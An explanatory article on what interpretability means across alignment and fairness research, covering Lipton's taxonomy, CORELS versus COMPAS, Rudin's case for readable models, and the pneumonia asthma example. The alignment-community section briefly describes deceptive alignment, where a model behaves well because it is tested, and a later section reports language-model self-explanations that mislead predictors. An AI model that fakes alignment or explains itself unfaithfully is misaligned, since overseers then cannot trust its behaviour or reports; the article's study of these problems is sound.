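# What "interpretability" means in machine learning safety and fairness research

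## The word and the two research communities that use it

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, or why it produced a particular one. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. The word covers scoring formulas short enough to work through on paper, letters telling people why a bank turned them down, and attempts to trace the computation inside a large language model. Two research communities use it a great deal. Alignment researchers study whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intended, often with severe future risks in mind. Researchers on fairness, accountability and transparency, known as the FAccT community after their main conference, mostly study harms from systems already in use.

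Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. The bank could easily convince one person that the model is interpretable without convincing others. A rejected applicant would be satisfied if the bank could tell her what counted against her and what she might change. A regulator would want to check the bank's reasons across all its applicants and see whether the model treats some groups worse than others. A statistician would ask whether each coefficient in the equation makes sense and whether fitting the model again would give the same ones. An alignment researcher, who more often works on language models, would ask what the system computes internally and whether that computation could produce something unwelcome in conditions nobody has tested.

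*A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) reports Zhou and Danks's conclusion that interpretability is relative to an audience rather than a property of the model itself. Published definitions seem to vary with their audiences too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey written for AI safety, defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey on where language models' data comes from, defines it as the degree to which intended users can understand why a model gave an output, with minimal cognitive load. If a specialist needed six months to work out one behaviour of a network, she would have succeeded by the safety definition, but by the second definition she would have shown that the network is not interpretable.

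### What a trained model is

In machine learning, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the formula on many examples, compares the results with the right answers, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The parameters then stay fixed, and the model can score new cases. Training is called supervised learning when the examples come with right answers, such as past loans marked repaid or not repaid.

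Here is a small one with invented parameters and three input variables: the average age in years of an applicant's accounts, her debt ratio, and her number of late payments.

z = 1 + 0.2 × (account age) − 3 × (debt ratio) − 0.5 × (late payments)

The estimated probability of repayment is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). An applicant with five-year-old accounts, a debt ratio of 0.4 and two late payments gets z = 1 + 1 − 1.2 − 1 = −0.2, which gives a probability of about 45%. Statisticians call this method logistic regression. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models using logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

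A neural network chains many steps of this sort, carried out by units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the result, called its activation. The network uses the same parameters for every input, but its activations change with each one. A large language model, a network first trained to predict the next piece of text, typically has billions of parameters and computes new activations for every word or part of a word it processes.

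Anyone who holds the file for such a network can print out every parameter and activation, so calling it a black box is slightly misleading. But nobody has an account of what the numbers stand for, and no engineer chose them. Barez and colleagues write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Secrecy is a separate problem. A company may keep a three-line formula confidential, and disclosure, meaning publishing or handing over facts about the system, would solve that problem. Disclosing a language model's parameters, however, would leave outsiders about as puzzled as the engineers who trained it.

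### Lipton's reasons and kinds

In a paper for a workshop at a 2016 machine learning conference, Lipton complained that researchers kept declaring their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He began with why anyone wants interpretability. Supervised learning already has a standard test, which is to hold back some of the data, let the model predict the answers, and count the errors. If that score captured everything people cared about, nobody would ask for an interpretation as well, so the request is a sign that the score leaves out something important. For example, an employer wants a hiring model to serve productivity, ethics and the law, but usually can't express ethics or legality as a quantity for the computer to maximise.

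He found five reasons in the literature. Trust was the one authors gave most casually, and he was not impressed by it. If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, a good test score should be enough. Trust is a separate reason only when it means something more, such as being comfortable handing over control. Then it matters which cases the model gets wrong, and whether a person would have got them right.

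Causality here means the hope that the associations a model learns reflect causes in the world, as the association between smoking and lung cancer did. Training doesn't guarantee that they do, but a readable model may suggest hypotheses for scientists to test.

Lipton used "transferability" to mean whether a model still works when conditions change, including changes the model itself causes. In his credit example, a borrower can ask for a higher credit limit and go on spending as before. Her debt ratio falls and her score rises, but she is no more likely to repay. In the toy formula above, cutting the ratio from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the estimate from 45% to about 60%.

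Informativeness matters when a person makes the final decision and wants more than the system's answer. A diagnostic system might help a doctor by showing her similar past cases, without revealing anything about how the system works.

The last reason is fair and ethical decision-making. Courts were already using predictions of reoffending, and accuracy figures gave little assurance that the predictions did not discriminate by race. Lipton connected this with the right to an explanation then under discussion in the European Union. He added that a person who wants to contest a decision needs reasons specific enough to be proved false, and a way to get the decision changed if they are. He found little in the technical literature that addressed this.

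To meet these demands researchers had proposed several quite different things. Lipton sorted them into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which takes in whatever else people can get out of a model after training. He split transparency by whether it applies to the whole model, to its parts or to the training procedure, which gives four kinds in all:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time.
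- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense: the training procedure has known properties, for instance a proof that it reaches one unique solution.
- Post-hoc explanation: an account of a prediction produced after training, such as a sentence, a heat map over an image or a similar past case, which need not describe how the model works.

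The toy credit formula has all three sorts of transparency, but two of them depend on its small size and plain inputs. Nobody could work through the formula if it had ten thousand input variables, and its parameters would lose their everyday meaning if the inputs were heavily engineered. Lipton therefore rejected the common claim that linear models, which add up weighted inputs as this one does, are simply more interpretable than deep neural networks. Anyone who makes that claim has to say which kind of interpretability they mean.

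He was also wary of post-hoc explanations, because people can tune them to sound convincing. He compared this to college admissions, where officers who cited an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" were often hiding racial or gender discrimination. A system optimised to satisfy its audience might likewise produce plausible but false explanations. Such explanations lack what researchers now call faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed.

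Lipton's main advice was to fix a definition before claiming anything about interpretability, but few researchers have followed it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected 617 papers on explaining models from three leading machine learning conferences and had a language model answer a set list of questions about each. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve, and only 11% included a study with human users. The researchers checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but the gap between 11% and 77% is wide enough that a fair amount of error would not close it.

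Lipton's terms have lasted better than his definitions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts his three kinds of transparency, but applies "algorithmic transparency" to finished models whose mathematical path from input to output can be examined. Lipton used the term for the procedure that produces a model.

His scheme also has gaps because of its scope and date. He dealt mainly with supervised learning and set aside reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives rewards and adjusts. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared a year after his paper. Researchers can explain the single number a credit model gives each applicant, but a language model that spends an hour writing and running code makes no single prediction to explain.

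Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained network by the internal computations that cause its behaviour, did not yet have that name when Lipton wrote. It does not fit neatly into either of his categories, transparency and post-hoc explanation. It studies a model after training, as post-hoc explanation does, but it tries to explain how the model works, which Lipton treated as a question about transparency. He knew of some similar early work, in which Google researchers altered pictures to excite chosen units inside an image classifier and dog faces appeared. Lipton classed this as post-hoc explanation, though he said the line between the two categories was not absolute.

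### The alignment and FAccT communities

The FAccT community meets at the ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which dates from 2018, and at AIES, a sister conference on AI, ethics and society. Its members ask whom a system harms, whether its errors hurt some groups more than others, who is responsible for those errors, and what people can do about decisions they think are wrong. They tend to study systems that assess people for credit, jobs or bail, or that recognise faces.

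FAccT is not mainly a technical conference. FAccT (2026) reports that it accepted 325 of a record 985 submissions for that year's meeting in Montréal. Only 32 of the accepted papers listed the development and deployment of systems as their primary focus, compared with 115 on evaluation, 78 on people's experiences with systems, and 100 on law, philosophy and power combined. In its 2027 call for papers, FAccT includes "Interpretability/explainability" among its topics, along with algorithmic recourse, meaning ways for a person to obtain a different decision. It also invites sociotechnical approaches to AI safety but excludes work on "purely hypothetical concerns". That rule could exclude alignment research about systems that do not exist yet.

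Alignment researchers ask whether a system has the aims its developers intended, whether it could be hiding others, and whether people would notice in time to stop it. They typically study large language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning. Interpretability matters to them because behavioural tests can mislead. A model may behave well because it is being tested. Barez and colleagues argue that the usual safeguards are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Those safeguards include training on human feedback and red-teaming, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Looking inside the network might catch what these methods miss. According to the survey, nobody yet knows whether current mechanistic methods are good enough.

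This community has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its papers appear at general machine learning conferences, on the websites of laboratories such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, and on discussion sites. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that most early mechanistic work came out on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, and that the field developed separately from other interpretability research.

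### How separate the communities are

Two studies have tried to measure the distance between the two communities. Both use the terms "AI safety" and "AI ethics", which are broader than alignment and FAccT but cover much the same people.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded papers whose main subject was neither field, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of safety terms among its keyword matches. A paper with only safety terms counted as pure safety, one with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and anything between as mixed. Of the remaining papers, 609 (9.5%) were mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored authors the same way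 and drew a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the set, linking coauthors.

In that network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a group. Chains of co-authors up to five steps long connected 16.9% of all pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, less than the 21.5% expected when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the group labels over the same network.

The separation is probably real, but some of the numbers are weaker evidence for it than they look. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are connected within five steps, so by this measure two ethics authors are on average slightly harder to connect than an ethics author and a safety author. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled. Most of that concentration therefore comes from the general shape of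 the network, in which a few prolific people connect almost everyone. The division into two camps is also rough, because 51% of the authors in the network had mixed records.

The keywords are a more serious problem. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keyword search wrongly flagged 41.3% of papers for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model corrected much of this, and two human annotators agreed with it more than 90% of the time on a sample of 120 of its decisions. But it only decided which papers stayed in. The safety or ethics score still came from counting keywords, and the list puts "interpretability" and "explainability" under safety and "transparency" under ethics. A FAccT paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants would match safety just for using the word "explainability". This may not matter much over thousands of papers on every topic, but for interpretability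 it means that the researchers assigned the word to safety before they measured anything. The version that Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026 reports the same main results.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what the two fields write about and whether they address each other. It covers 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The ethics collection consists of all 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and include preprints, which Roytburg and Miller had left out. One of the two authors read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels from a list of risks and up to three from a list of remedies.

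Lack of interpretability and explainability is a prominent concern in both fields, but they focus on different problems. Ethics papers examine automated decision systems that give people no explanation, an inappropriate one, or one they cannot act on. Safety papers focus on the model's internals and use mechanistic interpretability to understand, monitor and control its behaviour. Both recognise a need for intelligible explanations that lead people to trust a system as much as its abilities warrant and no more. The two concerns are similarly common in the annotations, where the label for absent, inappropriate or unusable explanations occurs 152 times and the label for lack of interpretability occurs 132 times.

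The two communities share more methods than concerns. Both use saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output, and counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Both also use autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it, but ethics researchers use them to find bias in what a model has learned, while safety researchers use them to find concepts that people can recognise. Ethics researchers have so far made little use of circuit analysis, which looks for the connected components inside a network that together carry out some computation.

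Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to check whether papers address the other field. The model read the full text of each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it addresses the other field's positions and one for how far it combines the two fields' concerns in one framework. They classed the 95.4% of papers that scored below 3 on both as "disengagement." Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 connect them critically, and 32 attack the other field's framing.

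A paper counts as "disengaged" by default if it never discusses the other field, and most technical papers have no reason to discuss a neighbouring field. "Disengagement", which the study describes as a deliberate refusal to engage, is therefore a strong word for what the scores measure. It may be more informative that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field.

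The scores are also less certain than their one decimal place suggests. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and their initial agreement with the language model was modest: 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. Only 100 of the papers they checked came from the more than 3,300 that the model had first labelled disengaged, so the model may have missed some that do engage. The finding about interpretability depends on the risk labels, which nobody checked against a second reader. The division into fields is also odd in places. For example, a 2025 paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi on the philosophy of mechanistic interpretability counts as ethics because it appeared at AIES.

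Most papers that cross between the fields are about whose values a system should follow and how to govern it, and few are about interpretability. Among disengaged papers, 18.6% carry the ethics list's label for transparency, explainability and interpretability as a remedy, compared with 3.4% to 9.7% in the three groups that engage or integrate more. These groups are small, and the differences are not statistically significant after Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh correct for multiple comparisons.

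## Simulatability in a bail risk score

American courts use risk scores to help decide who waits for trial in jail and who goes home. One of the best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe (now Equivant). COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using more than 130 pieces of information, many of them answers to a questionnaire. A sample questionnaire includes questions about how often the defendant has barely enough money to get by and whether a parent ever went to prison. The company keeps the formula secret, so nobody outside it can simulate the model (work through it by hand).

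Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a model that anyone could work through would predict just as well. They wrote a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) and ran it on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, all of whom had COMPAS scores. The news organisation ProPublica had gathered these records for an investigation that accused COMPAS of racial bias. CORELS learned the following list, here in paraphrase, for predicting whether a defendant would face a new charge within two years:

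1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

For a hypothetical 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, rule 1 does not apply but rule 2 does, so the prediction is a new charge and the rest of the list no longer matters. A 40-year-old man with three prior offences is too old for rules 1 and 2, and rule 3 requires at least four offences, so he reaches the last line and the prediction is no new charge. With one more offence, the prediction would have been a new charge. A reader can also find things to object to, such as a 19-year-old man with no record getting the same prediction as a man with ten prior offences.

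### How CORELS finds the list

CORELS starts with a stock of possible conditions, such as "man aged 18 to 20". For the Florida data it had about 122 of them, each combining at most two facts about a defendant. A rule list is an ordered selection from this stock. Each rule predicts whichever outcome is more common among the training cases that reach it and meet its condition. The program looks for the list with the lowest value of

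R = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ sets the price of an extra rule. Angelino and colleagues used λ = 0.005 for most of their work on these data, so a rule has to correct at least half a percent of the cases to earn its place. The final "otherwise" line is free.

There are too many possible lists to check them all. About 25 billion have up to five rules, and the researchers estimate that checking all those with up to ten would take 21 million years. CORELS avoids checking every list because the first rule that fits a defendant determines the prediction, so later rules can't correct an earlier mistake.

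Suppose the best list so far has R = 0.35, and CORELS is checking lists that start with three particular rules. Those rules misclassify 34% of all cases, and the penalty for three rules is 0.015, so the total is 0.355 before counting any mistakes on the remaining defendants. Every list that starts with these rules must have an R of at least 0.355, which is worse than 0.35, so CORELS can discard them all at once. Computer scientists call this kind of search branch and bound.

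Several other shortcuts reduce the search further. For example, some defendants have identical recorded facts but different outcomes, so any list must get some of them wrong, and CORELS counts those unavoidable errors in advance. Without this shortcut, the program ran for two hours and hit its memory limit before finishing. With all the shortcuts, it found the best list within about a second, then spent about a minute ruling out the alternatives. It examined 28 million openings in total.

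When nothing is left to check, the program has a certificate that no other list has a lower R. The certificate applies only to this formula, this set of conditions and these training cases, and it guarantees nothing about new defendants. It is a fact about the training procedure, so it is an example of algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, while the list is simulatable because it is short.

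### How accurate the list and the score are

Angelino and colleagues divided 6,907 usable records into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, if a medium or high score (5 or above) counts as predicting a new charge. The half-point gap is much smaller than the variation from one test to the next.

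Neither figure is impressive, because a court that predicted "no new charge" for every defendant would have been right about 54% of the time. More complicated methods, including random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees) and several other standard algorithms, showed no statistically significant differences in accuracy. Even a list of two rules, using only age and prior offences, did about as well.

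The comparison with COMPAS slightly favors the list. CORELS trained on defendants from the same county and on the same outcome used in the test, and reducing COMPAS's ten-point score to yes or no loses information. But the random forests trained on the same cases as CORELS, and they also tied with it.

Although simpler, the rule lists still had the racial disparity that ProPublica had criticized in COMPAS. Among people who went on to face no new charge, both COMPAS and the rule lists wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones. The rule lists do not use race, but Angelino and colleagues point out that Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more recorded crimes, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6 for white defendants. The list uses little besides age and criminal record. They argue that people can debate the list's fairness more easily because they can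 read it, but they do not claim that it is fair.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop CORELS, generalized from results like these in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that people should use readable models for decisions about bail, medicine or credit instead of building opaque ones and adding post-hoc explanations.

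Part of Rudin's argument is that explanations of black boxes can be unfaithful. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the person relying on it generally can't tell which cases those are. Even an accurate imitation may calculate its predictions differently from the original. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An imitation that used race might match most of its predictions, and anyone relying on it would then wrongly tell a defendant that the system flagged him because he is Black. She thinks ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

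Rudin also objects that COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and that judges are supposed to account for this themselves, though many may not know it. The rule list leaves out the current charge too, but anyone reading it can see that. Her other practical objection is that long forms make typing errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake.

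Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful quantities such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms she compared on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. Performance improved much more when simple models were shown to the engineers, who spotted errors in the data. She proposed a legal ban on black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task.

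COMPAS is an awkward example for this argument because Rudin considers it secret rather than too complicated to understand. She infers from its documentation that it would be quite readable if the company published it. CORELS matched the accuracy of COMPAS in Broward County, which shows that the secret formula and the long questionnaire added no accuracy there. CORELS also matched random forests, which is better evidence that complexity added no accuracy.

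Her point about faithfulness applies only to explanations that imitate a model's outputs, and a researcher who traces the computation inside a network is not building such an imitation.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin needed a reason to expect simple, accurate models in general, since ties on a few datasets might be luck. She found one in what the statistician Leo Breiman had named the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film: many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives the formal definition. For a class of models F, an error measure L and a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

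{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where f* is the best model in the class on the training data. If the best model misclassifies 33% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies 34% or less.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out conditions under which a large set of good models must contain a simple one. Every possible model can be represented as a point in a space where models that behave alike lie close together. If the set of good models is large, it may contain a ball of them. If it does, and simple models are scattered widely enough for every complicated model to have one nearby, then at least one simple model falls inside the ball and is nearly as accurate as the rest.

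Good models are plentiful when outcomes are noisy, meaning that cases with the same inputs turn out differently. Rearrest is noisy because two men of the same age with the same record may behave quite differently. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes how noise leads to simpler models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next, so a flexible model easily fits chance patterns in its training data and does worse on new cases. The analyst therefore has to use a simpler class of models. A larger share of that class is about equally good, and the argument about the ball applies again, pointing to an even simpler model.

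This makes a simple, accurate model likely but doesn't guarantee one for a particular dataset. A large Rashomon set could consist of slight variations on one complicated model, which is why Rudin asks for a set whose members make diverse predictions. Even if a simple model exists, it can be hard to find. CORELS is useful here because it determines whether there is a simple, accurate model among rule lists. If no short list fits the training data well, its certificate would show that too.

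### Images and text

The argument is weaker where there is little noise. Rudin (2025) grants in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a network can keep gaining accuracy by learning a more complicated pattern.

As a compromise for images, Rudin and her colleagues built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. In 2018 Rudin reported that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. A person can follow the addition, which is the calculation the network actually uses. But many layers of ordinary network still compute how similar two throats are, and nobody can do that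 part by hand, so the network is easier to inspect than an ordinary one but still not simulatable.

Her account fits language less well. She classes language as a problem without noise, which suits a task such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable. But language models first train to predict the next word, and that task is noisy because many different words could come next in most sentences. Even so, no short list of rules predicts text nearly as well as a large network. Her other condition, that a simple model lies close to every complicated one, seems to fail here.

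In AIhub's August 2026 interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin said that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. She accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can check and correct the output, as when software outlines organs on a medical scan. Her position on noisy, high-stakes problems such as loans and criminal risk is unchanged, and she now says that she and her collaborators have mathematical results to support it.

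### What people do with a model they can simulate

Rudin expects people to catch more errors when they can read a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting any data, and recruited participants through an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear model.

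The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two input variables (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. All four groups with a model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation differed. For each apartment, these participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

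Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it any more closely than participants who saw the eight-variable model as a black box. Adjusting the model's predictions for ordinary apartments made them less accurate, and most participants would have done better to copy them.

The last two apartments tested whether participants would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One of the two was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. Participants who could see the model's coefficients corrected this inflated price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, gave the same result.

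The researchers suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because the coefficients distracted them. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they had heard of the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients disappeared. The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, tested the suspicion directly by warning half of them that the layout was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again did worse on the unusual apartments, but with it there was no significant difference.

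The participants were lay people pricing apartments with one kind of model, so the results may not carry over to judges, who have training and see many more cases. Still, being able to simulate a model was clearly different from using it well in these experiments. A judge could apply the CORELS list correctly every time and fail to notice that a defendant's four offences all date from thirty years ago.

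Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did benefit from transparency themselves. They designed the test case by reading the model's coefficients and seeing that extra bathrooms would make its prediction wrong. Reading a model seems to help most when someone is looking for its weaknesses, and much less when a busy person is using it one case at a time.

### Long lists and small networks

In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, even though the model was only a linear formula. This fits Lipton's earlier objection to calling linear models inherently interpretable. He also argued that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a person could work through a network with three inputs and two units in a few minutes, but might lose her place in a list of 200 rules.

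Lipton also noticed that simulatability could refer to either the size of the whole model or the amount of work in a single prediction. These can differ greatly. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions in a row, with different follow-up questions for each answer, may contain 1,023 questions, but any one case needs only ten. Ten might be few enough for a defendant who wants to check her own result, but a court reviewing the whole system would have to read all 1,023. The gap is smaller for a rule list, since a defendant who matches none of the conditions has to go through every rule.

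Rudin can accept most of this. She criticises older tree-building methods for producing models with 200 conditions where five would do, and the λ penalty in CORELS is meant to prevent that. The objection does apply to anyone who calls a model interpretable simply because it consists of rules.

### Predicting a language model's next answer

By either measure, no one can work through a large language model by hand, so researchers test only the part of simulatability they still can, whether someone can predict what the model will do. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins can swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to say that starfish can swim too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader.

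*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-stage version of the test. The predictor, a person or another language model, sees a question, the model's answer and a related new question, and guesses how the model will answer the new one. The predictor then sees the explanation as well and guesses again, so any improvement is due to the explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran such a test on 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the questions came from tables of data on matters such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and each new question differed from the original in at most two details. Five other language models served as predictors. The researchers scored the explanations by

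gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

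Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. But it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

Mayne and colleagues treat predictive value as a measure of faithfulness, but Rudin's example about race is a reason for caution, because an explanation that cites race could help someone predict a model that uses only age and criminal record. The predictors in their study were also language models, so the scores show that the explanations contain useful information, but people may not be able to use it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests human users as well as language models.

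Results are worse when the questions are less structured. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had models explain mistakes and other unusual behaviour in response to open-ended requests. The explanations did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate, because they included confident, specific claims about what would have changed the models' behaviour, and these were often wrong.

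## Decomposability in a pneumonia model and a welfare check

Some models are too large for anyone to work through by hand, but their parts still make sense one at a time. This is decomposability, and generalized additive models are the standard attempt to achieve it. Such a model gives each input variable a curve of its own and adds up the results:

z = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

If x₁ is a patient's age, the curve f₁ turns age into points, positive or negative. β₀ is a starting score that all patients share. For a yes-or-no outcome, z converts to a probability as in the toy credit formula, which is the special case where every curve is a straight line. A doctor can read the age curve without knowing anything else about a patient, because a given age adds the same number of points whatever the other inputs are.

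Among pneumonia patients without cancer, the risk of death rises with age, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Separate curves for age and cancer can't represent this interaction. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) therefore used additive models with some pairwise terms, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader can view as heat maps. The program fits the single curves first, then ranks every pair of inputs by how well the pair accounts for the remaining errors, and keeps the best few.

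The program draws the curves using boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree may use only one input variable or one pair, so the trees that use only age add up to a single age curve. Software for fitting such models is now called the explainable boosting machine.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. The usual measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived (random guessing scores 0.5). On one of the project's datasets, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

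The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In the lecture slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home because earlier asthmatics had survived in intensive care.

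The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as leaving asthmatics out of the training data or removing asthma from the inputs. They rejected the networks anyway, because nobody could tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, so the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers went forward with logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

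Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 input variables for 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The new model had 56 terms, one for each input and ten for pairs of inputs. It gave asthma a negative score, as the older models had. The researchers could repair this by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Deleting a term does not shift the model's average prediction, because the program centres every term on zero and uses β₀ to represent the overall death rate.

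This is weaker evidence for the value of readable curves than it may seem. The rule learner had exposed the asthma problem in the 1990s, so Caruana and colleagues knew what to look for, and they did not test whether doctors would have noticed it unprompted. Two other curves are better evidence because they revealed patterns the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation before anyone used those terms.

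### Accuracy and size

The additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.858 on patients held back from training. Without pairs it scored 0.854, and logistic regression scored 0.843. Random forests and LogitBoost, which are much less readable, scored 0.846 and 0.849. The differences are small, but there is no sign that readability reduced accuracy. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

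Part of the improvement over logistic regression came from the shapes of the curves. For the older models, medical experts had divided measurements such as age into ranges. When Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on those ranges instead of the original numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

A score of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 adds about 0.35 points, raising the risk to roughly 14%, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, raising it to about 30% or more. Adding up all 56 terms for every patient would be tedious, but a doctor could check the few that matter most.

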